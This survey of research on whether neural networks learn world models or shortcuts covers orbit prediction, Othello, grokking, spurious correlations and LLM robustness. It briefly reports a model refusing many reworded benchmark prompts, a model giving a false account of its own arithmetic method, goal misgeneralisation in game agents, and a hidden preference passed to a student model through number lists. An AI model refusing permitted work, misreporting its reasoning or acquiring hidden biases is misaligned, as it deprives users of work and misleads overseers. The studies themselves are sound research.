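Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's laws, which explain them. They simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' pull on each other, and wrote each system as a sequence of positions a week or six months apart. The 10 million training sequences contained 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads in sequence. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position.

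On solar systems it had not seen, the model had an *R*² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet does not move.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means they continued its training on a new task with a small set of examples. The new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet,

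*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. When they supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, the network's predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, here by combining addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They ran it on five samples of the predictions and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. Another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

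To check whether the search itself caused these absurd formulas, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on an oracle, a simple predictor that is given the true masses, velocities and relative positions. For each new case, the oracle finds the two most similar training cases and predicts from their forces. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

The oracle shows that the examples were sufficient for a learner that already had the right quantities. It is less clear whether the network could have worked out those quantities. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star contains almost no trace of the planet's own mass, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum. But the force is proportional to that mass, so no learner could work out the force from the positions alone. The fine-tuning data partly made up for this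 by including two true forces from every test system, which a learner could have used to fill in the missing constant. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. This time the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/*eʳ*, which at least weakens with distance but is still the wrong law.

The training task also did not require computing forces. Since the simulated planets do not attract each other, every orbit is an ellipse, and Kepler's geometry predicts every position in the data as well as Newton's law does. The two score equally well on the held-out test, which makes this a case of underspecification.

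### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one consequence of Newtonian mechanics. To test for a world model more generally, Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A network that has a particular world model should rely on that model's states when it learns a new task from a few examples.

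The simplest case is a counter that moves along a line of five squares. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays, and the state is the square it is on. Starting from the first square, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second, so they lead to the same state. The researchers assign each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. They then record the labels it predicts for other sequences, and repeat the procedure with 100 sets of random labels. Writing *m*(*x*) for the fine-tuned network's prediction on sequence *x*, and φ(*x*) for the true state, they compute two measures:

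respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every sequence the same label would always treat sequences with the same state alike but would never distinguish between different states, so neither measure is enough on its own.

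On the line of five squares, every type of network tested named a legal next move 100% of the time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The orbit network did badly on a version of the probe for continuous quantities. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

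### Enough of the board

The longest-running argument about world models concerns Othello, a game on an 8×8 board in which players place discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and five colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained probes, which are small predictors, to reconstruct the board from the network's internal activity. In a more convincing test, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers changed that activity to match an edited board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

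The textbook also notes that the first probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves. Later researchers recovered the board with linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, by coding each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), this works even for a single-layer transformer.

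The inductive bias probe gave a less favourable result. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello, and its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. On the probe, however, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing state. A network with no Othello training, fine-tuned on the same small tasks, scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The transformer was worse at distinguishing different boards that allow the same legal moves (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.62). When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its board still frequently matched those on the true board. The network had recovered enough of the board to list the legal moves, which was all its earlier training had rewarded.

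The probe is a severe test, though. Because the labels are random, a learner scores worse if it treats similar boards alike, even though this is often sensible. Othello training helped a lot on more natural tasks. When transformers were fine-tuned to predict which player had more discs, the one trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. So the network had learned a good deal about the board, even if it didn't approach every new task in terms of the board.

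People who examined the individual units of such a network said it works as a "bag of heuristics", and others have said the same of how language models do arithmetic. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because many small rules could together produce a representation of the board that a probe can detect.

How well the rules hold up depends on the training games. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied the Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The probability it gives to illegal moves stays low for most of a game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. A version trained on championship games is much more fragile. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Vafa and others in which that version accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones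 also made it produce mostly invalid games. Random play reaches strange positions outside the narrow range that good players reach, so the random games probably contained many more cases in which a rule of thumb gives the wrong answer.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the way it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The network represented each bin by its own list of 768 numbers. These lists were random at the start, so those of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

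It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from these lists with a linear probe, they got an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't calculate a distance, let alone a force that depends on the square of that distance. They concede that the network might have stored a better map nonlinearly, and its accurate predictions suggest that it had good information about position somewhere.

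On a simpler problem with waves, they measured how the map's quality depends on the number of bins *V* and the number of training tokens *D*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, since nearby positions are then nearby numbers. Vafa's team had tried them and found they worked worse, apparently because errors accumulate. The network predicts each position partly from its own earlier predictions, so a small mistake grows until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every data size they tried.

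With the last 100 positions as input, the improved network still did not compute forces. It represented the size and shape of the ellipse, which is how Kepler described orbits. An accurate representation of the force appeared only when the researchers cut the input to two positions. The table gives the *R*² of the best linear probe in each case.

| Positions the network can see | Ellipse | Force |
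|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The reason lies in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet of mass *m* at position **r** moves approximately according to

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + (Δ*t*)² **F**/*m*

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network given only two positions can compute these terms with almost no learning, so it mainly has to learn the force. The probe's success is also less impressive than it looks. The equation can be rearranged to give the force's components as a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe could find them approximately in any network that represents all three. However, the probe also recovered the strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of the positions.

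### Did the researchers put the physics in by hand?

The abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that the added assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This is fair for two of the three changes, continuous coordinates and tolerance of noise, which would suit a robot arm or the weather as well as a planet. Even the third, the short view, assumes nothing about masses or inverse squares. Earlier researchers built in much more. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) describes a network designed around bodies and the forces between pairs of them, from which people could recover the law of gravity.

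But the network learned Newton's law rather than Kepler's ellipses because it saw only the two most recent positions, and Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that Newton's equation needs two. Networks that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who knew no mechanics and picked the setting with the best held-out score would therefore have ended up with the ellipse. The two-position limit would also be the wrong choice for a system whose future depends on its distant past.

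It's also unclear how much the Newtonian network gained. Liu and colleagues suggest that it would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. Their simulations were simpler than Vafa's, with one planet, a star of fixed strength and one time step. They also judged success with probes and didn't repeat the test in which the network had to learn forces from a few examples. A natural next experiment would be to send a second star past the planet, so that its path is no longer an ellipse but the law of gravity still holds.

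### A network that found a compact method

Networks sometimes find a general method without being steered towards it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 113 numbers around the dial. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

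At first the model memorised the answers, soon getting every training pair right but doing badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Working backwards from the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles. For inputs *a* and *b*, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

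cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *w* = 2π*k*/113

Each term is largest when *c* is the correct sum. With a single value of *k*, the correct sum would barely beat the runner-up, by 1 to 0.998. The network used five values of *k*, whose terms add up at the correct sum and largely cancel elsewhere.

The researchers tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's computation. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead. They also found that the general method had been forming gradually before the jump, and that the jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

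Grokking did not occur without a penalty on large weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common explanation, in which a memorising solution and a general one compete and the penalty favours whichever achieves the same result with smaller weights.

However, the task was unusually favourable. The memorised answers were an overfitted rule rather than a shortcut, so testing on the held-out pairs exposed them immediately. The training and held-out pairs also made up the entire problem, so there were no unfamiliar conditions in which the method could fail. The orbit network, by contrast, had an easier alternative that passed the held-out test, and its training did not penalise that alternative.

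Later researchers have disagreed about what these networks do. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small changes in design lead to a second method, called the pizza. The network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and checks which slice the midpoint falls in. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensated by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

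Then *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both kinds of network use the same procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found the same disc-shaped pattern in the supposed clock as in the pizza, and concluded that the clock does not arise in practice. But *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied Zhong's own measure to a new set of networks, and all of them scored on the clock side of the measure. It also reported that each formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial data made from the other, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses.

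Everyone in this argument accepts that the networks do trigonometry on circles and do not just look up answers. But after three years they still disagree about the details, even though the networks are tiny, every weight is public, and the task can be written on one line. This suggests that it will be hard to read a large network's assumptions off its weights.

### What carries over to large systems

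Simulated worlds are good for providing counterexamples. The orbit network shows that a system can predict unseen cases almost perfectly and still fail on a closely related question, and no result from a larger system can change that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found something similar in systems that learn to predict their surroundings and use the predictions to act. On simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three systems could earn high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate just a few steps ahead. When the input was images, predictions for the cart and pole went visibly wrong within 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

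Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say that success on such tasks wouldn't imply success on harder ones, but that a model that fails on them can hardly be expected to do better in more complex systems. The second claim is less secure than the first. The orbit network was trained only on positions, whereas a large language model's training data includes Newton's law many times, along with worked examples, so it may be able to state the law and apply it. How often a small network falls back on rules of thumb is therefore a poor estimate of how often a large one does.

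Direct tests of larger models are suggestive but limited. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments in each of five solar systems. They supplied a number for ten of those moments and asked the models to predict the other numbers. The numbers were forces, but the prompt didn't say so. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced all three. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models that take both images and text, only two of them closed frontier models. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions about physical scenes but struggled with quantities such as force and velocity. These failures may come from misreading the images as much as from lacking the physics.

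The probe and the oracle also both require a correct list of states. For an orbit, the list consists of masses, positions and velocities, but no one can write down such a list for a loan applicant or a patient with sepsis.

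## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test for a shortcut without knowing the full law behind the data, as long as they can name one feature that should not affect the answer, such as the colour of a digit. They build this feature into the training data so that it predicts the label, train a system in the usual way, and test it on data where the feature is missing or predicts the wrong label. The drop in accuracy shows how much the system relied on the feature.

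The same kind of test once revealed how a horse named Hans, who seemed to understand human language, was answering questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Many researchers still call a shortcut a Clever Hans effect.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made one of the standard tests, Coloured MNIST, from a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is below 5. The researchers deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels, so even a system that reads every shape perfectly is right only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green to agree with its label more or less often. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the proportions, which lead to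 these accuracies for the two simplest rules:

| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Ordinary training pools the two training sets, and colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of the pooled cases. The best classifier for the pooled data follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, by the log-odds arithmetic for two features. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network this way, and it scored about 17% on the test set, much worse than guessing.

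Their remedy uses the difference between 80% and 90%. In log-odds, colour deserves a weight of 1.39 in the first training set and 2.20 in the second, while shape deserves 1.10 in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that allow a single final classifier to be the best possible one in every training set, or environment, at once. Shape meets this condition and colour does not. In practice, the method minimises

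Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ (slope of *R*ᵉ(*w*·Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

where Φ is the network's output and *R*ᵉ its average loss in environment *e*. The slope is zero if neither stretching nor shrinking all the outputs slightly would reduce the loss. A network that goes by colour is overconfident in the first environment or too cautious in the second, so it pays a penalty, and λ sets the size of that penalty. With this method, the network scored about 67% on the test set.

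Developers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the information that IRM needs. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of the original digit collection mixed digits from different writers so that the training and test digits would be alike.

Later results for IRM were less encouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the original experiment by making colour the stable feature and the digit the unstable one, and the practical version of IRM failed most clearly in this setup. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another task with coloured digits and tried two ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, although a network given the digits in grey performed perfectly.

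### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a more realistic test, the Waterbirds data set, by placing birds cut from photographs on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A standard image classifier had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it handled worst, was 60.0%. It had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so it had probably memorised the exceptions and relied on the background to classify new pictures.

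The researchers found the same pattern in two data sets assembled by others. A network that sorted celebrity photographs by hair colour scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group, because few of the blond people in the training data were men. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. Words such as "never" were common in the contradictory training pairs.

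Their correction, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss:

max over groups *g* of *R_g*(*f*)

At first, the new objective did not improve results on the celebrity photographs and improved them only a little on the sentences. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the objective has almost nothing to reduce. The researchers therefore made it harder for the network to memorise the examples, either by stopping training early or by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times its usual size.

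| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Under ordinary training, the strong penalty increased reliance on the shortcut, because a network that can no longer memorise the exceptions keeps its average accuracy high by following the shortcut and misclassifying them. Combined with group DRO, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy by almost 25 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

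### The coin at the end of the level

A shortcut can also affect a long series of actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. An agent (a program that chooses actions) learned to play by trial and error and was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

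The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters in levels it had never seen, but it used these skills to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It is harder to notice than a loss of skill because the agent still finishes the level, whereas an agent that had forgotten how to jump would fall into the first gap.

The designers rewarded the intended behaviour, but in training, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" always earned the same reward. This is underspecification of behaviour rather than of predictions. Running right was probably easier to learn, since it doesn't require recognising a coin. The result does not show that the network represents the end of the level as a goal, because an agent with a habit of moving right would behave in much the same way.

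Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at a random position in a small percentage of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described further cases. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and received penalties.

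### What a correction has to be told

Group DRO worked on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues could label every training picture with its background. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the availability of such group labels a strong assumption. IRM doesn't need group labels, but it does need data from separate environments in which the shortcut varies in strength.

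Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels. The last layer of a network turns the features computed by earlier layers into an answer. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the method assumes a biased network has already learned to recognise the bird, and that its last layer merely gives the background too much weight. Developers therefore collect a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group and retrain only the last layer on it. Only this set needs group labels, and it should preferably consist of pictures the network has not trained on.

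Other methods start from an explanation of what the network uses. Suppose photographs of smiling people tend to have a bold watermark. Developers can compare the network's internal activity on images with bold and faint watermarks to find a direction in that activity that corresponds to the watermark. They can then remove this direction by projection, or retrain the network with a penalty on sensitivity to it. Both approaches need example images labeled for the watermark.

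Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead changes each image slightly until the network gives a different answer, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, checks the new answer. If the network switches to "smiling" when only the watermark has become bolder, the teacher says that the person is still not smiling. CFKD then adds the changed image to the training set with the correct label. The method needs no group labels, but the teacher must be able to judge the images without relying on the shortcut.

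All these corrections put an assumption back into the learned system in a form that people can read and dispute, such as a column of background labels. That assumption can be too narrow. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most corrections. On coloured digits, last-layer retraining did substantially worse after a similar change. The paper's own method held up best, a result that calls for the caution Efron recommended when inventors compare their methods with others.

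### A comparison with few counterexamples

In medicine, developers often have little data and few cases that contradict a shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared five corrections, not including IRM, under such conditions. For most tasks, they used 800 images for training and 200 for choosing settings. In the harshest versions, the misleading feature agreed with the label in 98% of the images, leaving eight exceptions per class for training and two for choosing settings.

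One task was to find cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differed slightly in colour. Before correction, the network scored 99.0% on the 200 images kept back from training, but 55.3% on a test with equal numbers of images from each of the four groups. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups for five of the nine data sets. The follicle data are an exception because their shortcut occurs naturally and the researchers did not change its strength.

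| Task and misleading feature | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital colour | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
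| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine data sets, but its worst-group accuracy for smiling was only 51.2%, about chance. On a second version of the tissue data, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The ranking also favours CFKD. Bender helped devise it, and its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which a hospital with only biased data would not have. Delzer and Bender ran group DRO and last-layer retraining outside their recommended set-ups. They applied both to networks that had usually memorised the exceptions already, which left little loss to reduce. Last-layer retraining came second on the follicle data, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

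Only two counterexamples per group were available for choosing settings, so a poor version of a network could be selected because it got both right by luck. This suggests that the shortage of counterexamples was at least as serious a problem as the choice of method. Delzer and Bender also note that earlier independent benchmarks gave mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the corrections.

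### Looking for shortcuts that nobody has named

Most of these corrections assume that someone already suspects the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain the group labels without that knowledge, using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the model's answer, then groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look for odd strategies. SpRAy worked almost perfectly for the squares, but gave no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. Of the 30 unsmiling faces it assigned to the bold-watermark group, only 20% belonged there.

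Some of its other mistakes may have revealed shortcuts that the researchers had not planted. On one version of the tissue data, it separated out images with a black bar across them, and on the hair data it grouped people by background colour.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose suspicious patterns in text, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for a given text. They kept the patterns that were associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. Then they had a language model edit texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed.

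Ten patterns in sentence pairs passed the statistical test. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds ratio between this combination and one of the labels was 10.

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to define groups for retraining the last layer of a toxic-comment detector. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% an earlier team had reached with hand-made labels. But the method can find only shortcuts that can be written as a line of code, which excludes many differences of topic and style.

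Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) ran a similar experiment with sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained classifiers on clips in which, for example, applause always came with laughter, then had other models describe the moments that had decided the answer. Four of the five classifiers had learned a shortcut, and the descriptions clearly exposed three of them. The fourth used wind to detect birds, but the description was only "continuous sound". The fifth had trained on dogs accompanied by clocks, and removing the clocks made no significant difference.

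A third method, from *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), shows where in an image a shortcut lies and how its location varies between images. However, the user must first name the suspected attribute and have roughly balanced data to train a reference model, so the method is better for investigating a suspected shortcut than for finding an unknown one.

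### How far planted shortcuts resemble natural ones

The dog and clock examples show that a system may ignore a correlation in its data. A network may also encode a feature without relying on it. For example, a probe may recover a picture's background from a network's activity even if the background has no effect on the answer. Similarly, a network can encode the bird's shape but give it hardly any weight, and last-layer retraining depends on this. To measure reliance, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Even then, an edit may alter something else in the text, and Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns at once, so they treat each measured effect as an upper limit.

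Planted shortcuts also tend to be stronger and simpler than natural ones. In Delzer and Bender's harshest tests, the planted feature alone gave the right answer for 98% of the training images, whereas size alone would give the right answer for about 82% of the follicle data. Before correction, the follicle network averaged 72.5% accuracy over the four groups, compared with about 51% for the networks that had learned from watermarks or background brightness. Gender, a more complicated feature than a watermark, also lowered accuracy less, even when it matched the right answer for 98% of the training images. The near-total failures in planted experiments are therefore a poor guide to how large the problem usually is, though the follicle network still got only 48.1% right in its worst group.

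Researchers also usually plant features that anyone would recognise as irrelevant. In a readable model of the coloured digits, a reader would at once notice the large weight on colour and object, as Rudin would expect. However, a large weight on follicle size might seem reasonable to a reader without specialist knowledge, because growing follicles are usually larger, even though the correct criterion is the number of cell layers.

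## Tests of large language models and agents

Most of the networks that relied on planted watermarks and backgrounds had learned a single task from a few thousand examples. A large language model learns by predicting what comes next in a large share of all published text, and its developers then train it further on instructions, problems and feedback. The models of 2025 and 2026 are therefore the best test so far of whether scale removes shortcuts, which Sutton and Geirhos disagree about. The test is difficult because developers rarely publish the training data, so outsiders have to infer what a model relies on from its behaviour.

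### Familiar problems in a changed form

A model may answer a published problem correctly because it worked the answer out or because the answer was in its training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains how two kinds of edit help to tell these apart. Changing a number changes the answer, so a model that only recalls the old answer will be wrong. Rewording the problem keeps the answer the same, so a model that reasons should still get it right, while one that memorised the wording may not. *ReverseMath* (2026) cites research suggesting that memorised answers and real reasoning may coexist in one model, in which case accuracy alone can't separate them.

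The best-known early test is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Accuracy dropped even when only the numbers changed. It dropped by up to 65% when they added a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as one saying that some of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average. The models tested are now two years old, and leading models have since become far better at mathematics.

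In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways without changing the numbers, the logic or the answer. One version spells every word backwards, another alternates the words of two different problems, and another lays the text out in a zigzag grid. The prompt always explained how to undo the change, which a person could do with pen and paper.

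GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, but it refused many of the altered prompts, so this figure is poor evidence of its mathematical ability. The five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had average drops of up to 54%, and some alterations reduced a model's accuracy to zero.

So at least two of the best models no longer depend much on familiar wording. The test is weaker evidence against memorised answers. The answers stayed the same, so a model could decode the text, recognise the competition problem and recall its solution. The results for open-weight models are hard to interpret because language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes backwards spelling harder for them than for people. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its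 length limit before finishing.

Golikov and colleagues then removed the need for decoding by putting several unaltered problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. Open-weight models of all sizes, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had already solved others in the same text. The closed models were less affected. Golikov and colleagues think that a model's earlier working draws attention away from the current problem. This weakness doesn't look like a shortcut, since the prompt contains no misleading cue that predicts the answer.

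### How a model adds two numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked inside a language model and found that a small share of its units does most of its arithmetic. Each of these units responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit the pattern. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". The model gives the right answer when enough of the heuristics agree on it, without using a general procedure for addition or a table of memorised sums.

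Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used circuit tracing, a method that follows how features inside a model affect each other and the output, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at around 92. Another worked out only the last digit, from a stored fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

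This works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. That is harder for a sum in the millions, so the method probably gets less reliable as numbers get longer, unless the model has further rules for the middle digits. The researchers also found the model using the same stored fact in contexts where it had to add without being given a written sum, including one about the year of a journal volume.

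When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. A model can therefore give a readable but false account of its own method. Rudin made the same complaint about adding a second program to explain a black box, though here one program produces both the answer and the explanation.

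Tracing a model's computation gives better evidence than asking the model, but the traces need checking too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a masculine "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a unit that causes the masculine word. If all the doctors in their examples are men, the unit might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Researchers need examples that separate the two to find out which is true. Without them, the explanation is underspecified in the same way as the model. Lee and colleagues also describe a real case in which an internal feature seemed to control refusals in conversations but failed to do so on ordinary web text.

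### A preference passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a kind of data bias that people can't see by reading the data. They gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student, which started from the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction, became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, did not.

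van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per teacher and confirmed the effect in a model called Qwen2.5-7B. It was larger for politicians than for animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

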